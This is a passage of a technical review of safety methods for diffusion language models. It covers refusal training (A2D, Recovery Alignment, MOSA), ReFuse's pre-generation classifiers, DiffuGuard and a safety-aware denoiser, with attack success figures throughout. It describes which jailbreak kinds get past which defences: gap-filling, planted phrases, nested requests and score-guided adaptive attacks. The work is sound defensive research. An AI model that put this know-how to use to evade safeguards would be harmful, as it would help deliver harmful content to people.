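The reinforcement learning helped somewhat by itself, but most of the improvement came from training on bad drafts. The trained model still failed half the time when given 32 harmful tokens, a quarter of the answer. LLaDA's basic sampler can't remove those tokens, so the model has to write something safe around them. The judge also reads the tokens the researchers supplied, which may account for some of the failures.

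The training also helped against attacks that work only through the prompt. The success rate of the attack designed to exploit priming fell from 58 to 11 per cent. For three conversational attacks, which reword or build up a request over several attempts, the rates fell from 44 to 10 per cent, from 81 to 45 per cent and from 93 to 72 per cent. Yamabe and Sakuma suggest that a harmful answer always passes through a partly harmful draft, whatever the attack, so the model gets another chance to recognise it. That protection is limited when the request itself hides its purpose, as the remaining 72 per cent success rate shows.

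LLaDA's average score on eleven capability benchmarks hardly changed, from 52.2 to 52.6. Its HumanEval score fell from 22.0 to 17.1, a loss of eight tasks out of 164. That could partly be chance, but LLaDA 1.5's score also fell, from 21.3 to 18.9. None of the eleven benchmarks measures how often the model refuses harmless requests. This omission matters because Yamabe and Sakuma found that training on harmful pairs alone made the model refuse too much, and they added BeaverTails' harmless pairs to correct it.

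Training each model took about 16 hours on four H100 chips and used only 128-token answers. LLaDA's failures rose at 512 tokens, even with an empty draft. Yamabe and Sakuma think this happens because a long row of blanks suggests a long answer, while refusals tend to be short. Hazimeh and colleagues saw the same rise with answer length, so a developer would probably need to train on longer drafts too.

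### A2D: ending the answer at any position

A2D ("Any-Order, Any-Step Defense") teaches the model a simpler response to a harmful draft, which is to fill every blank with the end marker, a special token that shows where a text stops. Diffusion models already use this token to fill unused space after short answers.

The training data, which Jeung and colleagues took from BeaverTails, has two parts. One pairs harmful requests with harmful answers. The other pairs both harmless and harmful requests with safe answers, so that the model also trains on normal writing. Their paper's main text gives the total as 30,000 examples, but the appendix gives 3,021, of which 1,733 are harmful.

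Training uses the same random masking as LLaDA's original training. The model is rewarded for predicting a target at each blank:

loss = −Σ log p(targetᵢ | partly masked answer), averaged over the blanks i

The target for each blank is the original token in a safe answer and the end marker in a harmful one. Because the number and position of the blanks are random, the model learns to stop at any position and any stage of generation.

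Jeung and colleagues tested A2D on 160 HarmBench requests with five kinds of attack, using 512-token answers. The table compares attack success rates, in per cent, for LLaDA with A2D, ordinary refusal training and preference training, which teaches a model to favour the safer of two answers.

| Training | Simplest prompts | Filling gaps in harmful text | Average of five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
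| None added | 14.6 | 82.9 | 60.2 |
| Written refusals | 5.0 | 79.6 | 51.5 |
| Preference training | 2.5 | 45.0 | 21.6 |
| A2D | 2.1 | 1.3 | 6.8 |

A2D also reduced the average attack success rate from 58.4 to 9.1 per cent for LLaDA 1.5 and from 40.2 to 2.8 per cent for Dream. It stayed effective when Jeung and colleagues changed the order in which the sampler filled positions. For LLaDA, the gap-filling attack succeeded at most 1.3 per cent of the time in each of five orders. An automated rewording attack succeeded more often, between 9 and 23 per cent of the time, and was most successful when the model wrote from left to right.

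Without A2D, Dream appeared almost perfectly safe against two attacks when it wrote from right to left, but only because it produced little except end markers. Tests therefore need to include harmless requests to show whether a model is refusing or has stopped working. This also applies to A2D, because its refusals consist of the same end markers.

On XSTest, the set of harmless requests that look harmful, A2D didn't cause any wrong refusals. A harder test used 70 long prompts of the same kind. LLaDA answered 56 per cent of them before A2D and 47 per cent after, a difference of six prompts. LLaDA 1.5 improved from 46 to 54 per cent, while Dream, which already refused most of them, went from 14 to 13 per cent. Both tests consist of requests, so neither shows whether A2D would also blank out legitimate edits of sensitive text.

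A2D training only slightly reduced LLaDA's average scores on general tests, from 66.6 to 66.2, and on mathematics and science, from 41.4 to 40.6. Its coding average rose from 32.6 to 35.0. Jeung and colleagues found that the model scored 63 on a broad knowledge test when the refusal token was the end marker, but 55 or 56 when it was an ordinary word. A2D took the same computation per training step as ordinary fine-tuning, and about a third as much as preference training.

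The end marker's probability also rises when the model detects harm, so a program can check it at the leftmost position after the first denoising step and stop generation if it is above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, LLaDA 1.5 refused harmful requests six times as fast and wrongly refused 1.6 per cent of XSTest requests. At 0.8, it refused 19 times as fast, but with somewhat more wrong refusals.

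One drawback is that an answer may be empty or break off mid-sentence without explanation. A service can detect this and show a standard message, but a downloaded model will just stop.

### Aligning the middle of the answer

Xie and colleagues designed their method, MOSA, for a service whose users can only send prompts. They found that LLaDA usually fills in an answer roughly from left to right, even though it doesn't have to. An automated attack that tried to control the opening of the answer succeeded 33 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for one aimed at the thirtieth token. They concluded that a refusal in the middle would be harder for an attacker to displace.

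The training data consists of 3,000 harmful questions, a set of refusal sentences and a set of harmful continuations. Each refusal sentence finishes with an end marker, so that even if the opening complies, the answer is cut short. For each question, the method picks one sentence s from each set and tries it at every place where it fits between tokens 20 and 60. The sentence's score is its log-probability at the best place:

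score(s) = max over starting positions k of Σ log p(token j of s at position k + j − 1), summed over j

reward = score(refusal sentence) − score(harmful sentence)

A reward of 15 means that the refusal is about 3 million times as probable as the harmful sentence, with each measured at the position where it is most probable. As in Recovery Alignment, training penalizes large departures from the model's original predictions. The reward covers only the middle positions, and training always starts from an empty draft.

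Xie and colleagues used MOSA to train LLaDA's refusals in the middle of the answer, which took about 12 minutes on two A100 chips. They then tested the model with eight prompt-based attacks. On HarmBench requests, the attacks' average success rate was 74 per cent against the original model and 8 per cent after MOSA. The most useful comparison is with a third version, trained in the same way but at the opening of the answer, against which the average was 30 per cent. LLaDA had already had some refusal training, so there may simply have been more left to gain in the middle.

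MOSA performed worst against attacks that hide a request inside a story or split it into innocent-looking parts, failing on about 14 per cent of requests. Scores for mathematics, general knowledge and coding fell by 0.5 to 2.4 points. Those tests provide little evidence about the benign refusal rate, which needs particular attention because MOSA's training used only harmful questions.

MOSA did much worse in an independent retest. Yamabe and Sakuma trained LLaDA with MOSA and found attack success rates of 27, 66 and 78 per cent on their three conversational attacks. With 16 harmful tokens in the draft, the rate was 80 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for Recovery Alignment. They used a different training set, which probably explains part of the difference from the original results. Xie and colleagues trained on many questions written in the style of known jailbreaks, and they credit those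 questions for much of the improvement in the version trained at the opening. The retest suggests that MOSA's results depend heavily on such data, and that MOSA offers little protection if someone can edit the draft.

### One half-finished draft

Suppose a user asks a masked model for instructions for a harmful task, and the answer has twelve positions. The sampler has already kept six tokens, "Here is the first step :", and the other six positions are blank. The completions below are invented examples of what each method is meant to produce.

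| Training | What the model puts in the six blanks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | [HARMFUL DETAIL] |
| Recovery Alignment | tell someone you trust . [end] |
| A2D | [end] [end] [end] [end] [end] [end] |
| MOSA | I can't answer this question [end] |

An ordinarily trained model has learned to begin refusals with "I'm sorry", but another token already occupies that position. The model has not been trained on this situation, and the most natural continuation of the visible words is harmful.

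Recovery Alignment trains the model on drafts like this to find an ending that is safe and still makes sense. A model trained with A2D only has to recognise that the text is harmful and stop, which is an easier task and may be why A2D works better when much of the answer is already in place. MOSA trains the model to put its refusal in the middle, even if the result reads oddly after the opening. This works only if the middle is still blank, so it would fail if the six kept tokens were there.

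### Comparing the training methods

| | Recovery Alignment | A2D | MOSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Harmful and harmless question-and-answer pairs | Harmful answers, plus safe answers to harmless and harmful requests | 3,000 harmful questions and two sets of fixed sentences |
| What training rewards | A finished answer that a reward model rates as safe and useful | End markers in harmful answers; the original words in safe ones | A refusal sentence being more probable than a harmful one |
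| Positions | Any | Any | Tokens 20 to 60 |
| Stage of generation | From partly filled drafts to the end | All stages | Empty draft only |
| Models | LLaDA, LLaDA 1.5, MMaDA | LLaDA, LLaDA 1.5, Dream | LLaDA |
| Attack success rate for LLaDA, before and after | 89% to 8% with 16 harmful tokens in the draft | 60% to 7%, average of five attacks | 74% to 8%, average of eight attacks; much higher in a retest |
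| Capability | Average unchanged; coding lower | Almost unchanged | Slightly lower |
| Benign refusals | Not among the capability tests | None on XSTest; mixed results on long prompts | Not among the capability tests |

The success rates in the table come from different attacks, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The gap-filling attack is the closest to a shared test. It succeeded on 1.3 per cent of requests to LLaDA after A2D training and 36 per cent after Recovery Alignment. The two teams used different requests, answer lengths and judges, but a difference that large is probably real. A2D trains the model with anything up to nearly the whole harmful answer in view, and lets it leave the gaps empty.

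On this evidence, A2D is the best starting point for a masked model, particularly one that fills gaps in users' text. It has been tested most broadly, needs the least computation per training step, and is the only method with direct measurements of refusals of benign requests. Recovery Alignment is worth considering where a product needs readable refusals. MOSA's quick training is attractive, but a developer should reproduce its results on other data before adopting it. None of these methods can stop someone who downloads the weights from training the refusals away.

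### Which models the results cover

All these training results come from masked diffusion models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Dream is the only one that its developers converted from an autoregressive model, and only A2D covers it. A2D worked well on Dream, but one converted model is weak evidence for a general rule. A model's earlier safety training also matters. MMaDA, a model for text and images, had none. Recovery Alignment cut MMaDA's failure rate on direct requests from 80 to 3 per cent, but the model still failed 34 per cent of the time when the draft contained 16 harmful tokens.

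None of the three methods has been tried on uniform diffusion, the kind that DiffusionGemma uses. In the example above, DiffusionGemma could still replace "Here is the first step" as well as the words after it. That might make recovery easier, but the model can also overwrite a refusal before it finishes the block.

Both A2D and Recovery Alignment look adaptable to DiffusionGemma. Training drafts would mix harmful text with random tokens instead of blanks, and A2D could train the model to predict the end marker at every position, including those that hold harmful words. The drafts would also have to include the vectors that DiffusionGemma passes from one step to the next, since text alone would not match the model's input during generation.

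Finished blocks are a separate problem. If the first 256 tokens comply with a harmful request, the next block starts from a fixed harmful opening, as it would in an autoregressive model. There is some encouraging evidence from autoregressive models. Jeung and colleagues adapted A2D to Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, and attacks that supply a harmful opening went from succeeding almost half the time to not succeeding at all. A developer working on DiffusionGemma would need to test separately for harmful text in the current block and in the block before it.

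## Filtering requests before any text is generated

Refusal training changes the model. A prompt classifier leaves the model as it is and scores each request for signs of harm before generation starts. If the score reaches a threshold, the service sends a refusal and the model writes nothing. The classifier can be a guard model, which reads the prompt's text. It can also be a probe, a much smaller program that reads the chat model's internal states. These are the vectors, or lists of numbers, that the network computes at every token. A linear probe turns a vector z into a score between 0 and 1:

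p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w·z + b))

The term w·z multiplies each number in the vector by a weight and adds up the results. Training sets the weights w and the offset b.

### What a prompt check costs

The time a prompt check takes depends on the length of the prompt, so it is the same whether the chat model writes 300 or 1,500 tokens per second. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports median times of 20.5 milliseconds for a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 and 86 milliseconds for the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4.

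With a faster model, the check takes a larger share of the total time. A 500-token answer takes about 1.65 seconds on Gemma 4 with multi-token prediction and 0.34 seconds on DiffusionGemma. An 86-millisecond check would add about 5 per cent to the first and 25 per cent to the second, although these timings come from different test set-ups. A service can hide the delay by running the check alongside the first denoising steps. A typical DiffusionGemma block takes about 0.16 seconds, so the check would usually finish before any text was final. The service would waste computation only on requests that it then refused.

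Probes need even less compute, because they use internal states that the chat model has already computed. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The best probes performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

### What prompt classifiers miss

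A probe can score very well in testing by learning the typical wording of harmful requests. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on several autoregressive models. The probes were more than 98 per cent accurate on new examples from the training datasets but caught only 0 to 43 per cent of harmful requests from two other datasets. They also flagged most requests that kept the structure of a harmful sentence but had a harmless subject, such as a question about making bread instead of a bomb.

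In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) found that probes can learn more than wording. On XSTest, where harmful and harmless requests share alarming words, his probes clearly outperformed a classifier given only the text. On another dataset, their advantage was smaller for some models, and the probes flagged 29 to 42 per cent of harmless requests that sounded harmful.

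Guard models also trade off missing harmful requests against flagging harmless ones. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compares them by F1, which combines the share of harmful items caught with the share of flags that are correct. WildGuard scored 84.8 and LLaDA-Guard, itself a masked diffusion model, scored 84.9. Llama Guard 3 and 4 scored lower but were better than WildGuard at accepting harmless requests that look harmful.

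Prompt classifiers have particular trouble when the structure of the input hides its purpose. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers got past Anthropic's earlier prompt filter by spreading a request through harmless material. Hazimeh and colleagues found the same weakness when they tested a prompt classifier with LLaDA. About 1 per cent of direct harmful requests succeeded, compared with 23 per cent of requests nested in harmless-looking text and 63 per cent of inputs that left gaps for the model to fill. The classifier may miss so many of the gap-filling inputs because part of their harmful meaning is in text that the model has yet to write.

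### Reading the blank positions

In a masked diffusion model such as LLaDA, a filter can also read the vector that the first forward pass computes at each blank position, before the sampler has kept any tokens.

An autoregressive model has no states for future positions, so a probe can't detect signs of an answer before the model starts to write and has to follow the text as it appears. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built such a probe for Reflection AI's Beam model. It reads every token of the prompt and the answer. When both were set to flag at most 5 per cent of harmless conversations, the probe caught 93.1 per cent of harmful passages and a language model that read the text caught 72.7 per cent. The probe used one additional chip and reduced throughput by 0.6 per cent.

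*Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding* (2025) gives some reason to expect such signs in a masked model. It found that on some tasks, up to 99 per cent of answers were already correct halfway through the denoising steps, though that is much later than the first pass.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models*, looked at the first pass itself. They added up the probabilities that the model gave at the blank positions to 36 tokens typical of refusals, such as "sorry", and 32 typical of compliance, such as "sure":

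R₀ = total probability of refusal tokens ÷ total probability of compliance tokens

AUROC measures how well R₀ separates harmful requests from harmless ones. It is the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. For direct harmful requests, the AUROC was 0.86 to 0.90 across LLaDA, LLaDA 1.5 and Dream. For inputs whose structure hid the intent, it was 0.15 to 0.49.

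A figure of 0.15 is much worse than chance, although Bach and colleagues call those low figures near chance. It means that the harmless request had the higher ratio 85 per cent of the time. R₀ detects when the model is about to refuse, so it fails when an attack has already made the model likely to comply. A better filter would have to recognise harm even when the model is not about to refuse.

### How ReFuse makes a decision

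Hazimeh and colleagues built ReFuse, a filter that combines a prompt classifier with a classifier trained on the full vectors at the blanks.

1. The model processes the prompt alone. ReFuse averages the final-layer vectors over all the prompt tokens.
2. The model processes the prompt followed by a row of blanks, 256 in the main tests. ReFuse averages the final-layer vectors over the blanks.
3. One linear classifier turns the first average into a score, p_prompt, and another turns the second into p_response.
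4. ReFuse combines the scores: s = λ·p_prompt + (1 − λ)·p_response. The weight λ is between 0 and 1.
5. If s is at least the threshold τ, the user gets a fixed refusal. Otherwise the model generates its answer as usual.

Suppose that λ is 0.6 and τ is 0.5. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

| Request | p_prompt | p_response | Combined score s | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request nested in an innocent-looking text | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.56 | Refuse |
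| "How can I kill a Python process?" | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.41 | Answer |

With the same threshold, the prompt classifier alone would have allowed the harmful request and refused the harmless one. A rule that refused whenever either score reached 0.5 would have stopped the harmful request but still refused the harmless one.

Hazimeh and colleagues built both classifiers from 1,024 harmful and 1,024 harmless requests, using 80 per cent for training, 10 per cent for choosing λ and τ, and 10 per cent for a first test. The harmful requests were all plainly worded, so the training data contained no jailbreaks. Half of the harmless requests were everyday instructions. They trained the response classifier on the first 16 states of the denoising process because this worked better at the blank stage than training on the whole process.

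The response classifier seems to detect mainly harm, not just an approaching refusal. Its median score was 0.998 for harmful requests that LLaDA went on to answer and 0.008 for harmless requests that it refused. The classifier still missed some harmful requests, since a tenth of those that LLaDA answered scored about 0.06 or less.

The second pass is also LLaDA's normal first denoising step, so the only extra computation is one pass over the prompt. That is less than 1 per cent of the total when an answer takes 128 steps. A version that skips the extra pass and takes both averages from the second pass refused 4.63 per cent of ordinary requests to LLaDA, about six times as many as the standard version.

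ReFuse needs access to the model's internal states, so a company that buys text through an ordinary web interface can't use it and has to rely on a guard model.

### What ReFuse stopped

Hazimeh and colleagues tested ReFuse on the same nine test sets they used for the undefended models. They counted an attack as successful only if the filter let it through and the model then gave a harmful answer. All figures in the table are percentages.

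| | LLaDA-8B | LLaDA 1.5 | Dream-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, no filter | 63.29 | 61.05 | 44.27 |
| Attack success, prompt classifier alone | 11.27 | 12.34 | 20.33 |
| Attack success, response classifier alone | 11.58 | 13.13 | 32.38 |
| Attack success, refusing if either classifier flags | 3.74 | 4.17 | 15.57 |
| Attack success, ReFuse | 3.31 | 3.99 | 13.23 |
| Ordinary tasks refused, ReFuse | 0.74 | 1.48 | 1.48 |
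| XSTest requests refused, no filter | 12.22 | 10.00 | 28.33 |
| XSTest requests refused, ReFuse | 15.56 | 15.56 | 33.33 |

On LLaDA, the two classifiers had similar averages but missed different attacks. The gap-filling attack succeeded 6 per cent of the time against the response classifier and 63 per cent against the prompt classifier. An automated rewording attack succeeded 30 per cent of the time against the response classifier and 2 per cent against the prompt classifier. Against ReFuse, the rates were 9 per cent for gap-filling and 1 per cent for rewording. Most of ReFuse's gain over the prompt classifier therefore came from the gap-filling attack, which is specific to models that fill gaps.

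Dream's average attack success rate of 13.23 per cent comes mostly from requests nested in harmless-looking text, 87 per cent of which still succeeded. Without that set, the average would be 4 per cent. The blank positions did not help on this set, since the response classifier alone stopped none of the attacks. Adding a safety reminder to the prompt cut the success rate on the same set to 9 per cent, although the reminder was much less effective on LLaDA. A developer using Dream should test the reminder and the filter together.

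LLaDA refused 22 of 180 XSTest requests without ReFuse and 28 with it. Four of the six additional refusals were for questions about historical events, so a service for journalists or historians should test such questions separately.

ReFuse still worked when Hazimeh and colleagues changed the answer length and remasking rule. With 512-token answers and low-confidence remasking, direct requests succeeded 43 per cent of the time without the filter and 3 per cent with it. Gap-filling attacks got past the filter more often as answers grew longer, succeeding under 1 per cent of the time at 64 tokens and 15 per cent at 512.

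Classifiers trained on LLaDA also worked on LLaDA 1.5, which is the same model after further training, and left an attack success rate of 2.62 per cent. Tsatsos found similar stability in four autoregressive model families. A provider may therefore be able to keep its classifiers after a modest update, but should measure both error rates again.

None of these attacks was designed to get past ReFuse. When an automated attacker received the filter's score as feedback, it succeeded on 11 per cent of its harmful goals within nine rounds. Ordinary users would see only whether the service refused, which gives them less feedback for improving an attack, so a provider should keep the score private. Hazimeh and colleagues didn't test attackers who can inspect the classifiers.

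### A million requests a day

Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. Applying the LLaDA rates gives these daily counts:

| | Harmful answers | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 63 | About 0 |
| Prompt classifier | 11 | 3,700 |
| ReFuse | 3 | 7,400 |

With ReFuse, 97 of the 100 harmful requests would fail, but only about 1.3 per cent of all refusals would be correct, because harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by about 10,000 to one. A single refusal is therefore very weak evidence against a user, and a provider that suspended accounts after one refusal would mostly punish innocent people.

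The number of harmless requests refused is also very uncertain. The rate of 0.74 per cent comes from 4 refusals in 540 test questions. The 95 per cent confidence interval is about 0.2 to 1.9 per cent, or 2,000 to 19,000 refusals a day. The prompt classifier's rate comes from 2 refusals, so the difference between the two filters could be chance.

Real traffic also differs from the test questions, which covered school science, mathematics and short programs. If 10,000 of the daily requests resembled those in XSTest, the service would refuse about 1,560 of them, though LLaDA would have refused about 1,220 even without the filter.

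The harmful requests would differ too, since real attackers can choose the method that works best. If all 100 harmful requests were nested, about 14 would succeed on LLaDA and 87 on Dream.

Long prompts could be another weak point. Kramár and colleagues found that a linear probe averaging over the whole prompt missed 99 per cent of attacks placed in very long documents, probably because the harmless text outweighed the harmful part. A probe that used the highest-scoring stretch of ten tokens missed only 3 per cent. ReFuse also averages over the whole prompt, and Hazimeh and colleagues capped its inputs at 1,024 tokens, so a provider that accepts long documents should test ReFuse on them first.

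### Choosing the threshold

A lower threshold stops more harmful requests but also refuses more harmless ones. To set ReFuse's threshold, Hazimeh and colleagues tried many combinations of λ and τ and kept those where reducing one type of error would increase the other. From these they picked the point where the trade-off curve bends most sharply.

That method works for comparing research systems, but not for a busy service. It gives the two error rates roughly equal weight, although in the example a change of one percentage point in each rate affects one harmful request a day and about 10,000 harmless ones. The tuning set also had only about 100 harmless requests, so each mistake changed the measured rate by about one percentage point. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it refuses fewer than one harmless request in 1,000, a service would need to test at least 3,000 harmless requests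 and refuse none of them.

Kramár and colleagues set their threshold by minimising a weighted average of the errors. They gave false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks, because real attacks are rare. The right weights depend on how serious the harm is. A service might accept thousands of wrong refusals to stop one more answer about biological weapons, but it would not accept them to stop one more rude joke.

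A provider can make this choice explicit by calculating how many more harmless requests it refuses for each additional harmful answer it prevents. In the million-request example, moving from the prompt classifier to ReFuse prevents about 8 more harmful answers and refuses 3,700 more harmless requests, or about 460 for each answer prevented. Hazimeh and colleagues also tried a small neural network in place of the linear classifiers. It lowered attack success from 3.31 to 1.63 per cent but raised refusals of ordinary tasks to 2.59 per cent, or about 11,000 more harmless requests refused for each further harmful answer prevented. When they adjusted its threshold to match the linear version's refusals on XSTest, attack success rose to 2.84 per cent, which suggests that most of the apparent improvement came from refusing more often.

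A provider can also send flagged requests to a second, more accurate classifier instead of refusing them immediately. In one of Anthropic's systems, a classifier that used little compute passed about 10 per cent of traffic to a more accurate one. At that rate, a million requests would need 100,000 second checks. At 86 milliseconds each, these would take about 2.4 hours of processing, compared with 24 hours to check every request. The second classifier will clear some harmful requests by mistake, so the provider has to measure the errors of the whole system.

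Cunningham and colleagues ran a later two-stage system on live traffic without letting it block anything. It flagged 0.05 per cent of requests, or 500 in a million, compared with 0.38 per cent for Anthropic's earlier filter. The figure isn't directly comparable with ReFuse's, because Anthropic's system also checks answers and covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it does show that a narrow filter can have a very low refusal rate in practice. A provider could test ReFuse on live requests in the same way before letting it block any.

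### Applying the method to DiffusionGemma

ReFuse can't work unchanged on DiffusionGemma because the model's blocks start with random tokens, so there are no blank positions to read. The vectors the model passes between steps don't help at the start either, since they are all zero before the first step, according to Engels and colleagues. The random tokens would also affect the states a classifier reads, so the same request could get a different score each time.

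The first denoising pass may still help a filter, because DiffusionGemma's predictions after one step can already show the answer's length and topic. A developer could train a response classifier on the states from that pass, using many different random blocks for each training request so that the classifier learns to ignore the noise. Hazimeh and colleagues tested only masked models, so it is unknown how well this would work.

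Filtering at this stage would probably add little computation. Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma processes the prompt separately before denoising, so a classifier could read the resulting internal states without an extra pass. Using the first denoising pass would not require an extra one either, because it is already part of normal generation. Averaging the score over several random starting blocks would make it steadier, but each additional block would need another pass, or about 8 per cent of the work for a typical 12-step block.

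Longer answers would need further checks, because a classifier applied to the first block's states does not directly examine later blocks. The service could repeat the check on the first pass of each new block, when the model's input already includes the text finished so far.

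## Steering the text while it is being generated

A filter that runs before generation, such as ReFuse, can only refuse a request or let it through. Once a diffusion model starts writing, a developer can also change the text before any user sees it, because a draft of the whole block exists at every denoising step. A program can detect an unsafe phrase, blank it or make its words less likely, and let the model write something else there while keeping the text on both sides. A service could also hold back and rewrite an autoregressive model's text, but it would have to discard everything after the first bad word.

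Models rarely make such repairs on their own. In *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models*, Lee, Han and Kim (2026) scored the tokens in LLaDA's first block by how closely their internal states resembled those of harmful text. In successful attacks, 80 per cent of the tokens that scored as risky when the sampler kept them still did so 32 steps later, compared with 64 per cent in failed attacks.

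### DiffuGuard: random selection, then repair

Li and colleagues designed DiffuGuard around two findings about LLaDA. The first concerns the standard sampler, which keeps the predictions with the highest confidence. Under some jailbreaks, refusal words such as "sorry" and compliance words such as "here" both had high probabilities in the model's deeper layers, at different positions. The sampler keeps whichever is more probable, even if the difference is small. Choosing at random instead lowered the success rate of a set of published jailbreaks from 24 to 21 per cent, but it also lowered accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 75 to 64 per cent.

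The second finding is that early choices matter most. Fixing "Sorry" as the first word made harmful answers less common, and it worked better the earlier it happened. DiffuGuard therefore uses the most randomness at the start. It ranks predictions by

score = (1 − α) × confidence + α × random number between 0 and 1

α = α₀ × (1 − (step − 1) ÷ (total steps − 1))

The starting value α₀ is 0.3 for LLaDA and 0.7 for Dream. If a harmful token has a confidence of 0.95 and a safe one 0.80, an α₀ of 0.3 ranks the safe token higher about 21 per cent of the time at the first step, but about 1 per cent halfway through.

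The second part of DiffuGuard audits the first block and repairs it if necessary.

1. The model processes the bare harmful request, and separately the full prompt with whatever the attacker added. DiffuGuard averages the output-layer states in each case.
2. It calculates the safety divergence, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two averages. The divergence is zero if the two vectors point in the same direction.
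3. If the divergence is at least 0.1, the sampler blanks 90 per cent of the finished block, choosing the positions at random.
4. The model refills the blanks in eight extra steps. At each position, it may not reuse the token that was there before.

The audit score comes from the first denoising step, so it reflects the prompt and not the block's final text. Computing it also requires the bare request, and the published algorithm gives no rule for extracting that from the full prompt. Researchers running a benchmark already have the bare request, but a service has only the full prompt the user sent.

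Li and colleagues tested four masked models against six attacks, using 128-token answers, 64 steps and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. DiffuGuard combined with a self-reminder, a short safety instruction added to the prompt, reduced the average attack success rate from 47.9 to 14.7 per cent. The table gives the average success rate of the six attacks, in per cent.

| Model | No defence | Reminder alone | DiffuGuard alone | Both |
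|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 47.1 | 30.4 | 31.1 | 17.5 |
| LLaDA 1.5 | 46.7 | 28.2 | 32.0 | 13.4 |
| Dream | 34.9 | 34.0 | 7.6 | 9.4 |
| MMaDA | 62.7 | 39.7 | 40.4 | 18.3 |
| Average | 47.9 | 33.1 | 27.8 | 14.7 |

On three of the four models, adding a few sentences to the prompt worked about as well as DiffuGuard. Most of DiffuGuard's effect on LLaDA came from repairing answers to two attacks designed for diffusion models, one that relies on gap-filling and one that plants phrases in the draft. The gap-filling attack succeeded 98 per cent of the time without the repair stage and 52 per cent with it.

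The repair stage is also sensitive to its settings. When Li and colleagues raised the divergence threshold from 0.1 to 0.3, the gap-filling attack's success rate went back up to 96 per cent. When attackers adapted their prompts to the audit, the planted-phrase attack's success rate against the combined defence rose from 24 to 66 per cent.

### Why later tests of DiffuGuard disagree

In November 2026, Hazimeh and colleagues published a re-test in which DiffuGuard lowered LLaDA's average attack success rate from 63.29 to 46.09 per cent over nine test sets. This drop of 17.2 percentage points is close to the 16.0-point drop for DiffuGuard alone on LLaDA in the original test. The larger fall reported in the original test, from 47.9 to 14.7 per cent, is an average over four models and includes the effect of the reminder.

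The similar totals hide a disagreement about which attacks DiffuGuard stops. The table gives success rates against LLaDA in per cent.

| Attack | Original test: before | Original test: after | Re-test: before | Re-test: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap-filling | 99 | 52 | 97 | 94 |
| Planted phrases | 94 | 60 | 67 | 70 |
| Automated rewording | Not tested | Not tested | 100 | 47 |
| Request nested in harmless text | Not tested | Not tested | 100 | 71 |

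The repair stage, which accounted for most of DiffuGuard's effect in the original test, seems to have had almost no effect in the re-test. Hazimeh and colleagues used the released settings without tuning them, generated 256-token answers in 128 steps and used WildGuard as the judge. Their undefended LLaDA already selected tokens at random, so DiffuGuard's randomness could make less difference. The threshold experiment suggests one possible explanation for the failed repairs, which is that the divergence was slightly lower in the new set-up and the audit therefore rarely triggered a repair. Counting how often it did so would test this explanation.

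Three other teams ran DiffuGuard for comparison with their own methods. Their results are in *The Tokens Strike Back*, *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (Yusuf, Jiang and Park, 2026) and a paper by Lee and colleagues. The next table gives the gap-filling attack's success rate against Dream, where the original result was strongest.

| Test | Judge | No defence, % | DiffuGuard, % |
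|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 99 | 7 |
| Yusuf and colleagues | HarmBench classifier | 62 | 6 |
| *The Tokens Strike Back* | HarmBench classifier | 82 | 33 |
| *The Tokens Strike Back*, same answers | Llama Guard | 81 | 84 |
| Hazimeh and colleagues | WildGuard | 94 | 90 |
| Lee and colleagues | Average of Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss | 36 | 57 |

The results range from near-elimination of the attack to a clear increase in harmful answers, though the rows aren't directly comparable because the teams used different requests and settings. In *The Tokens Strike Back*, two judges assessed the same answers and disagreed about whether the defence worked.

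The repaired answers in that test were barely readable. Their perplexity, a measure of how poorly another language model predicts a text, was 537, compared with 11 for the undefended model. The repair could also overwrite words that the attacker had supplied. When the researchers restricted it to the original blanks, the HarmBench classifier's figure was 69 per cent instead of 33, although the two versions also used different audit thresholds. Part of the apparent protection may therefore come from overwriting the attacker's text. Developers who want to use DiffuGuard should test it on their product's exact model and settings, with more than one judge.

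### The Safety-Aware Denoiser

Yusuf and colleagues' method changes the model's predictions before the sampler chooses from them. It needs no training, only 500 to 1,000 examples of text the developer wants to avoid, such as harmful answers, toxic comments or private passages from the training data.

The idea is to treat each prediction as a mixture. Let π be the probability that the current draft belongs to an unsafe text. Then

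model prediction = (1 − π) × safe prediction + π × unsafe prediction

Solving for the safe prediction gives the update rule:

safe prediction = model prediction + β × (model prediction − unsafe prediction), where β = π ÷ (1 − π)

So β is the odds that the draft is unsafe. If π is 0.2, β is 0.25. The rule is exact when β and both predictions on the right are exact, but the method has to estimate β and the unsafe prediction from the examples.

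1. It compares the draft with each unsafe example, position by position, and gives more weight to the examples that match better.
2. It takes the weighted average of the examples' tokens at each position as the unsafe prediction.
3. It sets β to the average match multiplied by η, a strength that the developer chooses.
4. It applies the rule to the logarithms of the probabilities, which prevents negative results. Each new probability is proportional to (model probability)^(1+β) ÷ (unsafe probability)^β.
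5. The sampler then continues as usual. The correction runs for roughly the first quarter of the steps, because applying it for longer can damage the text.

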